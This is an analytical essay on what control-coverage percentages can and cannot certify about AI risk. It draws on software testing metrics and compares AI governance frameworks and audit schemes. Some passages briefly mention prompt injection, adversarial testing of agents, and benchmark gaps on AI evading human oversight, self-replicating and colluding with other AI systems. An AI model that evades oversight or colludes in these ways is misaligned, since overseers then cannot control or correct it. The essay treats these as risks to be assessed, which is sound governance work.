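# What a percentage of controls tested can and cannot certify about AI risk

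## What a percentage of controls tested counts, and how software coverage is measured

Control coverage is the percentage of an organisation's listed controls that someone has tested. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. For an AI system, the controls might include a rule that a person must approve risky actions, a filter on the system's output, a log of its actions and a network barrier between it and other computers. A company can report its control coverage to its board, its customers or a regulator. Software engineers have used a similar figure for decades, the share of a program's code that its tests run, and have a good deal of experience with what it misses.

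Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails, editing files or paying invoices. The company lists 100 controls for the agent and tests 95 of them, and all 95 pass. Its control coverage is 95/100, or 95%, and its pass rate among the tested controls is 95/95, or 100%. If 30 of those tests had failed, coverage would still be 95%, because it measures how many controls were tested, whatever the results. Neither percentage measures how often the agent would cause harm, or how much, so "95% tested, all passed" does not imply that about 5% of the danger remains.

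### Testing a control's design and testing its operation

The risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines a control broadly, as any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", a definition reproduced in *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. A measure can therefore be listed as a control because of its purpose, and someone still has to find out whether it works.

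Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, auditors test both the design and the operation of a control. To test *design effectiveness*, an auditor checks whether the control would meet its aim if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test *operating effectiveness*, the auditor checks whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

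One of the invented company's controls is an approval rule. Each of the agent's actions has a risk score from 1 to 10, in whole numbers, and a person must approve any action scored 7 or higher. If an action scored 5 could empty the company's bank account, the rule is badly designed and fails to protect the company even when everyone follows it exactly. If 7 is a sensible threshold but the software lets some actions scored 7 through without approval, the design is fine but the operation is deficient. A reviewer can't detect this second problem by reading the policy, because the policy doesn't show how the software behaves.

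The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control assessment more broadly, as determining how far an organisation's controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome. The outcome matters most to anyone worried about harm, but testing a control in isolation may not show whether it produces that outcome. For example, a log can record every action an agent takes, exactly as designed, without limiting harm, because nobody reads it.

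"Tested" can also describe checks that provide very different amounts of evidence. PCAOB ranks an auditor's methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. But this is only one type of assessment, and NIST's *assessment object* lists specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals among the things an assessor may examine. If the invented company uses the word loosely, its 95 tested controls might consist of 60 for which somebody read a document and 35 for which somebody tried to get a forbidden action past the barrier. The percentage would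 be the same if somebody had tried this on all 95.

Neither NIST nor the PCAOB treats the number of controls tested as the result. NIST's notice for the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) describes control assessments as "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". An auditor following PCAOB standards has to test only the controls that bear on the assessed risk, can usually skip redundant ones, and gives an opinion on the controls as a whole. The auditor treats a missing necessary control as a deficiency in design, but the gap does not affect the company's percentage, because a missing control is in neither the tested controls nor the listed ones.

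### Three tests and three scores of 100%

Software coverage works in the same way, with the parts of a program in place of the controls. This is the program behind the approval rule:

```
decision = "allow"
if score > 7 and not approved:
    decision = "block"
return decision
```

The program starts from "allow" and changes to "block" if the score is above 7 and nobody has approved the action. This is a fault because the policy applies at 7 or higher, but the program allows an unapproved action scored exactly 7.

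The company's tester writes three tests. The program should output "block" for an unapproved action scored 9. It should output "allow" for an unapproved action scored 2 and for an approved action scored 9. These tests form a *test suite*, a set of tests run together on one program.

Every test needs an *oracle*, which is the testers' term for whatever decides if the test's outcome is right or wrong. William Howden's 1981 description of oracles, quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, includes tables, values calculated by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that a person has to judge each outcome if nobody has automated the oracle. In the example, the oracle is the written policy, and all three tests pass under it.

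*Statement coverage* is the number of executable statements that the tests run, divided by the total number of executable statements. This definition comes from *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. The program has four statements, and a test with the unapproved action scored 9 runs all of them, so that one test gives 100% coverage. A program that blocked every action would also pass it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes the testing author Glenford Myers, who called statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

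*Branch coverage* is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise. The program has one decision, the "if" line, which can be true or false. Testing the unapproved action scored 9 makes it true, which gives 50% coverage. Adding the unapproved action scored 2 makes it false and brings coverage to 100%. (ISTQB also counts the plain steps from one statement to the next as branches, but this makes no difference here once both outcomes have occurred.) A suite with full branch coverage always has full statement coverage, but the reverse is not always true.

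Both tests so far use unapproved actions, so they would still pass if the programmer had left out "and not approved". *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires tests that would catch this omission. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it, and this decision has two: "score > 7" and "approved". In addition to branch coverage, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition changes the decision by itself. The unapproved actions scored 9 and 2 show this for the first condition, because they differ only in whether the score is above 7 and lead to different decisions. Adding a third test, an approved action scored 9, shows it for the second condition, because only approval separates it from the unapproved action scored 9. With all three tests, MC/DC is 100%.

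Aviation regulators chose MC/DC because testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2ⁿ tests to cover all combinations. Some airborne software has decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 36, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while covering all combinations needs about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, required MC/DC for the most critical software and allowed branch or statement coverage for less critical software.

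All three figures are now at 100%, all three tests pass, and the fault at 7 is still there. Testing the one remaining combination, an approved action scored 2, would not expose it. The criteria require "score > 7" to come out both true and false, which scores of 9 and 2 achieve, but they don't require any evidence that 7 is the right number or that "above" is the right comparison. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether a number is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but code that wrongly used 500 as the limit would pass both. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing any such comparison slightly below the threshold, slightly above it, and exactly on it.

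Testers can also measure coverage of the policy instead of the code, which gives different percentages for the same suite. The policy sorts actions into two groups, those scored 1 to 6 and those scored 7 to 10. Equivalence partitioning, a technique that ISTQB teaches, counts the groups that have at least one test, on the theory that any member of a group will do as well as any other. The suite covers both groups, so its coverage is 100%, leaving aside scores outside the scale. Boundary value analysis, which ISTQB also teaches, counts the tested values at the ends of each group, because developers make more mistakes there. The three tests use none of those values, which are 1, 6, 7 and 10, so coverage by this measure is 0%.

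### Five mutants

Everything up to this point measures what the tests reach. Mutation testing measures whether they would fail if the program were different. An engineer, or more often a tool, makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the suite on every copy. Each altered copy is a *mutant*. If at least one test fails on it, the suite has "killed" the mutant, in the usual jargon, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed. Five mutants of the approval program give these results:

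| Change to the program | Score 9, unapproved | Score 2, unapproved | Score 9, approved | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "above 7" becomes "at or above 7" | pass | pass | pass | survives |
| "above 7" becomes "below 7" | fail | fail | pass | killed |
| "and" becomes "or" | pass | fail | fail | killed |
| "not" dropped | fail | pass | fail | killed |
| "block" becomes "allow" | fail | pass | pass | killed |

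The suite catches four of the five mutants, so the mutation score is 80%. The surviving mutant is more useful than the score because it shows which test is missing. It blocks unapproved actions scored at or above 7, while the original program blocks only those scored above 7. The suite passes both versions because it has no test for an unapproved action scored exactly 7. The policy requires that action to be blocked, but the original program allows it, so adding the test reveals the fault. In this case the mutant is the correct program, because the deliberate change happened to repair the mistake.

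This only works if the oracle is sound. Suppose the tester runs the program on an unapproved action scored 7, sees "allow", and records that as the expected result. The new test then passes on the original program and fails on the surviving mutant. The mutation score rises to five out of five, even though the fault is still there. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an aviation-industry document that describes this as a natural tendency among testers who start from the code. Testers avoid this mistake by working out the expected results from the requirements.

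The score also depends on which mutants someone chooses to make. PIT, a tool that makes mutants of Java programs, applies the change from "above" to "at or above" by default and leaves several other changes optional. Suppose the company adds two mutants to its five, one that changes the threshold from 7 to 6 and one that changes it from 7 to 8. The three original tests kill neither, because 9 is above both numbers and 2 is below both. The score drops from 80% to about 57% (four out of seven), although the program and tests are the same.

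Some mutants cannot be killed by any test. With whole-number scores, "above 7" and "8 or higher" are the same rule, so no test can detect a change from one to the other. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, follow the usual practice of leaving such *equivalent* mutants out of the count. Someone has to inspect a surviving mutant by hand to tell whether it is equivalent, so researchers who work with large programs often assume that any mutant the developers' full suite fails to kill is equivalent. This tends to overestimate their number. For the three tests here, it would discard the one mutant that leads to the fault, and the score would be 100%.

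### From statements to controls

Control coverage and software coverage are both ratios of items exercised to items on a list, and both are useful for showing what has not been exercised. The company can identify its five untested controls and test them. Both figures are also available when every test has passed. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, consider this a great advantage, because a suite that finds nothing is the hardest to assess: either the tests are weak or the software is mostly correct. The company's 95 passes have the same two possible explanations, weak tests or controls that mostly work. Experiments with software have disagreed on how much a higher percentage increases the likelihood that the software is mostly correct.

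Control coverage is much coarser than the software measures. The approval program has four statements, one decision and two conditions, but it is only one of the 100 items on the company's list. It passed its three tests, so it is one of the 95, and it would count the same with one test or three hundred. The nearest equivalent in software would be the share of a program's functions that the tests call at least once, which is a weaker requirement than statement coverage.

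A control may also involve people. The small program always gives the same answer to the same input, so one test with an unapproved action scored 9 is enough to show how it handles that input. But the employee who approves the agent's actions might refuse a payment on Monday and approve an identical one on Friday. The PCAOB therefore treats testing over a longer period as stronger evidence, but a count of tested controls does not show how long the testing lasted.

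The two measures differ most in their denominators. A tool can count the statements in a program, and two engineers who run it on the same code should get the same total. They still have to choose which code to measure. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of the source code, the text the programmer wrote, might run 75% or less of the statements in the object code that a compiler generates from it. No tool can count a company's controls in the same way. People decide what goes on the list, often starting from a framework that others drew up, and how finely to divide it. The invented company can therefore change its coverage without running a new test or changing how dangerous the agent is. If it merges its five untested controls into one, coverage becomes 95/96, or 99%. If it removes them from the list, coverage is 100%. If it adds 20 controls that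 it needs and does not yet have, coverage falls to 95/120, or 79%.

Missing items are a problem in software testing too. ISTQB notes that tests based on the code may not reveal "defects of omission", where the programmer never implemented a requirement. Suppose the policy also said that an approval lapses after a day, and the programmer forgot. No statement in the program deals with the date, so the tests can still run every statement and coverage stays at 100%. Under the aviation guidance, testers address this by first writing tests for every requirement and then measuring how much of the code those tests ran. For controls, the equivalent of the requirements would be a list of harms the company wants to avoid. Checking the controls against that list would reveal any harm that has no control, which a list of controls alone would not show. PCAOB's auditors similarly ask what could go wrong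 in an account before they look for the controls that address it.

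## Which controls AI governance frameworks list, and which risks the lists leave out

A company can take its list of AI controls from a published framework, but "95% of controls tested" would mean something different under each one. One framework contains 38 controls, another contains 247 control objectives, and a third is not really a list of controls. Some frameworks have an outside auditor check the items, while others have the company answer questions about itself.

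### Five frameworks and who checks them

The longest of these lists is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body for cloud computing security. It started with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1, from mid-2026, has 247, as Bregkou reports in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). Thirteen of the controls deal with the security of the AI model itself, for example against theft or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. CSA divides responsibility for the objectives among five roles, such as the company that trains a model, the company that builds an application on it and the customer who uses the application.

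CSA also runs a scheme called STAR for AI, in which companies publish how they meet the matrix. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that at Level 1 a company fills in a 320-question questionnaire without any third-party audit. One question in CSA's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A company that rereads its policies every year could truthfully answer yes even if nobody has ever carried out an audit. The questionnaire also has room for evidence, and a company can have its answers scored by an automated system called Valid-AI-ted. CSA presents a pass as assurance that the company did its self-assessment with care. That assurance has some value because self-assessments vary widely in quality, but the software scores what the company wrote about a control and doesn't test whether the control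 can be bypassed.

Level 2 adds outside auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* calls the 20 November 2025 launch an "initial version". At launch, a company needed a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and a questionnaire that had passed the automated scoring. Auditors checked the management system, while software scored the answers about the controls. The Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) now also accepts a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and certification bodies can assess the matrix as part of either ISO audit. A Level 2 designation from December 2025 may therefore rest on less testing of the controls than one from December 2026.

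Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. According to Colby (2026), who works for an audit firm, the standard's Annex A lists 38 controls under nine themes (*CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*). The organisation writes a statement of applicability, listing the controls it applies and justifying the omission of the others. Accredited certification bodies then audit the system. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a full audit at the end, according to *Certification Frequency*, by the compliance vendor Sprinto.

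ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems but does not prescribe how. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises this and adds that the standard lacks a mature library of controls matched to particular threats to AI. Two companies with the same AI agent could therefore assess its risks differently, adopt different controls and both receive a certificate.

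AIUC-1 is narrower, since it applies to particular AI agents instead of a whole organisation, and it includes attacks on the agent. Sigman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) gives an auditor's account of the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC, the company behind the standard, looks for gaps in the customer's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent with adversarial scenarios to see, for example, whether it leaks data, follows injected instructions or uses its tools unsafely. An independent audit comes last. The standards body BSI is one of the auditors, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its part as an audit of operational controls. So AIUC runs the attacks after helping the customer prepare, and the independent auditor judges the evidence. A customer with many agents typically begins with the riskiest, which is sensible, but a certificate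 for that agent provides no evidence about the others.

SOC 2 reports are older and aren't specific to AI. An accountancy firm writes the report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover security and, if the company wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses its own controls to meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often between three and twelve months. In a SOC 2 examination of an AI company, the auditor might test who can log in to the servers and how engineers approve code changes, but never test how the model responds to a dangerous request. A buyer who sees only the SOC 2 report therefore has very little evidence about the model. AIUC-1 leaves general IT security to SOC 2 and ISO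 certificates, so it can complement a SOC 2 report.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance organised under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and nobody certifies compliance with it. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). Each organisation decides which actions to take, who checks them and how often. Under one item in Measure, organisations should start with the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure, but a percentage of controls tested leaves out that record.

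### Coverage formulas from governance dashboards

Vendors and consultants publish formulas that turn governance work into percentages. Whitenack (2026), in *How to measure AI governance compliance*, proposes several for the software vendor Prediction Guard. Cavallo, in *AI Governance Metrics Playbook*, offers 28 metrics, most of them percentages. Among researchers, Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, use a coverage ratio in a model of what happens when employees do their work with personal chatbot accounts. Four examples:

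| Measure | Number on top | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Control coverage (Whitenack) | AI systems with enforced controls | total AI systems |
| Evidence completeness (Whitenack) | controls with automated evidence | total applicable controls |
| AI inventory coverage (Cavallo) | AI systems with a complete governance record | total known AI systems in production |
| Technical control coverage (Bello and Hastings) | active families of technical controls | 7 |

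The first measure is called control coverage but counts systems, so a system with one enforced control and a system with fifty could each add one to the total. None of the four measures requires a test. Whitenack's second measure comes closest, because automated evidence at least shows that a control was running, and he insists that auditors want to see the control working rather than a document about it. But a log can show that a filter checked every request without showing that it stopped the harmful ones.

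Cavallo's formula measures inventory coverage only against the AI tools a company knows about. He estimates that a large enterprise actively uses 40 to 80 AI-enabled tools on average, and that fewer than half are in its formal inventory. Suppose a company uses 60 tools, knows of 25 and has a complete record for each of those 25. Its inventory coverage is 25/25, or 100%, which is Cavallo's target, although it has records for only 42% of the tools it uses. If it then discovers ten more, it is better informed, but its score falls to 25/35, or 71%, which is below the 80% at which Cavallo starts to speak of "governance theater".

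The result of Whitenack's formula depends on what counts as one system. He describes a customer-facing assistant that the business regards as a single product, although it contains three model endpoints, two servers connecting it to company data and one external service. He counts this as six AI systems, because each part can fail and can be governed separately. He also says a regulated enterprise that believes it has one AI system usually has between five and fifty. His reasoning is good, but the choice has a large effect on the percentage. If a company has this assistant, fully governed, and one ungoverned model that screens job applicants, its coverage is 50% by product (one of two) and 86% by component (six of seven), even though the applicants face the same model in both cases.

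Bello and Hastings give each of their seven families of technical controls equal weight. The families include tools that stop confidential data from leaving the company and tools that manage who can access what. A company at the third of their five maturity levels uses three families, which gives 43%, and at the fourth level it uses six, which gives 86%. They do recognise that a framework can look more complete than it is. Frameworks assume that the organisation owns the AI, so Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of a framework's nominal coverage can be enforced when employees use their own accounts:

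gap = 1 − 0.25 × (share of risks nominally covered)

In the model, even a framework that nominally covered every risk would leave a gap of 75% at the lowest maturity level. The gap shrinks as the company turns on more families of controls, to about 17% with six of the seven. Bello and Hastings make clear that the 25% covered at the lowest level is an assumption, not a measurement, so these figures illustrate the direction of change but don't measure any real company's exposure.

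### From 71% to 98% without a new test

The company with 95 tested controls could raise its percentage by removing or merging untested ones. Published frameworks only partly prevent this, because a company still decides which of the listed controls apply to it and how many internal controls to write for each. Suppose the company starts from the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and has tested 27 of them, or 71%. It could raise that percentage by deciding that some of the untested controls don't apply.

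| What the company does to its list | Tested | Listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 38 controls | 27 | 38 | 71% |
| Excludes eight untested controls as not applicable | 27 | 30 | 90% |
| Then merges the last three untested controls into one | 27 | 28 | 96% |
| Then splits ten tested controls into three each | 47 | 48 | 98% |

The agent is the same in every row, and nobody has run any new tests. The company could also have lowered its coverage to 45% (27/60) by keeping all 38 controls and splitting each of the 11 untested ones into three.

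Each of these steps can be honest. A company that never trains a model may have good reason to exclude controls on training data, and the statement of applicability is useful because the company has to write that reason down. But excluding a control doesn't remove the risk it addresses. The company could still buy a model trained on data that someone had tampered with.

The division of roles in CSA's matrix raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company that builds applications is responsible for 160 of the 247 objectives and has tested 152. It can report 95%, although it has tested 62% of the whole matrix. The 95% figure describes the company's own work more fairly, but its customers also depend on the other 87 objectives, and the figure doesn't show whether the model's developer or the cloud provider has tested those.

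Coverage also depends on how finely a framework divides its items. One untested item lowers coverage by 2.6 percentage points on a list of 38 and by 0.4 points on a list of 247. Revisions also change the percentage. If version 1.1 of the matrix only added four objectives to the previous 243, a company that had tested all 243 dropped from 100% to 98% on the day of the release.

CSA's comparison of its matrix with other frameworks shows how much depends on whose list is the denominator. For each framework, CSA counted how many of its own 247 objectives the framework matches fully, partly or not at all:

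| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

AIUC-1, the only one of these frameworks for which adversarial testing of a particular agent is a central part of the assessment, scores less than half as much as ISO/IEC 42001. Bregkou attributes this to scope, since 97 of AIUC-1's 104 missing objectives cover areas such as physical security and human resources, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. Without those 97 in the denominator, its full matches rise from 28% to 47% (70 of 150). CSA rates the alignment of both frameworks as "High" and gives each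 four stars out of five, so its analysts evidently didn't rely on the raw percentage alone either. The other seven gaps are more informative than any of the percentages. They are real omissions specific to AI, including testing how a company would respond to an AI incident.

The comparison also covers only the ways CSA's matrix goes further than the other frameworks, which is what CSA set out to show. Any risk that the EU AI Act covers and the matrix leaves out would not lower the numbers in the table.

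### Risks missing from the lists and from the tests

To find risks that the frameworks miss, researchers can compare them with a separate list of things that can go wrong.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, read five frameworks to see how well they address ten causes of failure in government bodies. They collected the causes from the research literature and official guidance. One is "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without the organisation's knowledge. Another is "speed asymmetry", which means that an employee can adopt a tool in minutes while a rule about it takes months or years. Two of the frameworks, NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, are about AI, and the other three (NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT) cover security and IT in general. For each cause, the researchers rated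 a framework "Full" if it had explicit controls or lines of accountability, "Partial" if it had general guidance that an organisation would need to adapt considerably, and "None" if they found nothing relevant.

Of the 50 ratings, 6 are Full, 23 Partial and 21 None. No framework has a Full rating for more than two of the ten causes. Even a ministry that followed all five frameworks would have a Full rating for only four causes: buying AI without a proper policy, weaknesses at suppliers, data crossing borders and decisions that nobody can explain. All five are rated None for alert fatigue (security staff missing real attacks among the false alarms) and shadow AI.

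The gap on shadow AI directly affects coverage figures. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. They also point out that AI tools with consumer interfaces don't appear on an organisation's usual asset registers. An organisation could therefore test every control on its list while its staff paste confidential files into a chatbot that none of those controls covers.

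The exact counts deserve some caution. They are the judgement of three researchers, who have not yet done the interviews and case studies they plan to use to validate the causes. The text and the table also disagree in places. According to the text, no framework addresses the "governance vacuum", meaning that no department is in charge of employees' use of AI, but the table rates all five frameworks as Partial on it. NIST's AI framework gets one of the six Full ratings, on unexplained decisions, because of its "Explain function", but none of its four functions has that name. The finding on shadow AI is more reliable, because a single relevant control in any of the five frameworks would refute it.

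*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines NIST's AI framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line, and four industry experts checked their findings. The researchers recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, followed as written, could weaken security, for instance because it was vague or impossible to enforce. They found 136 concerns in total and calculated that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the UK toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

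The first figure, 69.23%, is a share of the concerns that the five researchers noticed in NIST's framework and the other documents and could agree on, not of all AI security risks. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good evidence that they applied the same definition. It doesn't show that the list is complete, since all five could have overlooked the same concern. A company's control coverage has the same weakness, because it is also a percentage of a list that may be incomplete. The individual concerns are probably more useful than the percentage, because someone can rewrite a vague provision once they know which one it is.

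In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in tests instead of frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, names 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that matter for large-scale risks. The researchers took the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which of the 22 categories each question tests. On a sample of 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

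More than half of the questions, about 105,000, tested the tendency to hallucinate. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Offensive cyber capabilities had 31 questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities had 17, and autonomy had 5. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks and put coverage at 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

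These percentages are shares of the questions, not of the risk, so 88.2% doesn't mean that the benchmarks test for most kinds of manipulation. Much of that 88.2% comes from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Prandi and colleagues counted almost 89,000 of its factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. Some questions also count more than once in the total of about 213,000 labels. Even the 0.4% for loss of control overstates how much the benchmarks test it. Of the 844 questions in that category, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The other 31 cover everything else under loss of control.

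The low figures partly reflect which benchmarks went into the study. Prandi and colleagues' survey of what developers report includes SecureBio, a set of biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but their analysis of six benchmarks does not. The analysis also excludes the specialised and often confidential evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. So the count of 17 CBRN questions doesn't show that developers hardly test for CBRN risks. But a developer could run all six benchmarks, report nearly 200,000 test questions and still have no evidence on whether its model can evade human oversight.

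### What the frameworks claim to certify

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that nobody designed them to measure risk. Bregkou describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system standard, and NIST's documents as "risk frameworks, not control catalogs" that intentionally leave infrastructure security to other publications. On this view, NIST's score of 7% against CSA's matrix is not a failing. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* largely accepts this defence of the documents it criticises. It objects to the many organisations that use the documents as security guides and assume that compliance will protect them.

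The reply is fair, and it also settles what a certificate can't be evidence for. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that an organisation can comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. (The paper proposes its own standard to fill this gap, so it has a stake in the gap being large.)

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, distinguish governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. Activity consists of policies, controls, reviews and audit evidence. It has governance value only if it helps the organisation see, decide or correct something. Reducing risk requires a further mechanism that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Simons and Broniatowski had a language model play four roles at a lender, from executive to system owner, and apply NIST's framework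 to difficult cases involving two AI systems. The simulated staff generally had little trouble turning the framework into activity within their own roles. Reducing risk was the hardest step, and the framework fitted a conventional credit-scoring model better than an AI assistant whose effects depend on how loan officers use it. Because a language model both wrote and scored the 120 responses, the experiment is not evidence of how often real companies fail at each step. The distinction is still useful because control coverage measures only activity.

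Some lawmakers and certifiers have treated the frameworks as more than standards for management systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* describes Level 2 as demonstrating "global AI compliance, safety, and operational transparency". BSI says AIUC certification helps organisations to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". That is a claim about the agent's risk, although BSI's own role is to audit the customer's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

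## Whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults

A company that offers a high percentage of tested controls as evidence of safety assumes that a higher percentage means better testing. Software researchers have checked the equivalent assumption many times by comparing how many faults test suites with different coverage catch. Suites with higher coverage usually catch more, but they also tend to contain more tests, and researchers have disagreed about how much of the benefit comes from the coverage itself. Groce and colleagues point out that if the number of tests explained all of the benefit, counting tests would be easier and better than measuring coverage.

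### 31,000 suites from five programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. Each program had between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured the coverage of each suite and used mutants to estimate how well it caught faults.

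They measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of suites. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also killed more mutants, minus the share in which it killed fewer. At a tau of 0.8, the suite with higher coverage killed more mutants in 90% of pairs and fewer in 10%. At 0, coverage predicted which suite killed more mutants no better than chance.

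For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, tau was between 0.80 and 0.85 across suites of all sizes, but roughly zero among suites with the same number of tests. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. So when two suites had the same number of tests, the one with higher coverage killed more mutants about half the time for Joda Time and roughly 73% to 92% of the time for Apache POI.

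The Apache POI figures use the share of all mutants that a suite killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated a second score, the share killed among the mutants in code that the suite ran. Suppose suite A runs 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, A kills 40% of all mutants and B kills 42%, so B has the higher first score even though A tests the code it runs more thoroughly. With suite size fixed, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the first score and a low correlation with the second. For the database system HSQLDB, suites that ran more code tended to test it less thoroughly, with a correlation of −0.35 between coverage and the second score even before suite size was fixed.

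Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. The three kinds in the study ranked the suites almost identically, with a tau of at least 0.91 between any two of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation industry's requirement for MC/DC may therefore add cost without adding quality. This goes further than their evidence, because they measured a related criterion instead of MC/DC itself, and their suites rarely reached very high coverage, while the aviation rule requires 100%. Some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only when it is very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes accept that they could have missed such an effect, but reply that it would be of little use to most developers, who never reach that level.

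### One suite from each of 232 projects

Most developers have one test suite and want to know whether it is good enough. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, therefore compared different projects rather than many suites for the same program. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. They could measure both the statement coverage and the mutation score of the developers' own suite for 232 of these.

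Statement coverage predicted mutation score well, with a tau of 0.82, and did better than branch coverage or path coverage (a measure of the routes that tests take through the code). Gopinath and colleagues also report an R² (the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for) of 0.94, but this overstates the fit. They forced the line through zero, which is reasonable because a suite that runs no code can't kill any mutants. However, the usual R² formula for such a line measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which inflates the result. Suppose every project had 90% coverage, with mutation scores spread evenly between 60% and 95%. Coverage would not help tell the projects apart, yet R² would be about 0.98.

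Tau doesn't have this problem. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, R² was still 0.95, but tau fell to 0.46. A project with 95% coverage is very likely to have better tests than one with 20%, but its advantage over a project with 85% is much less certain.

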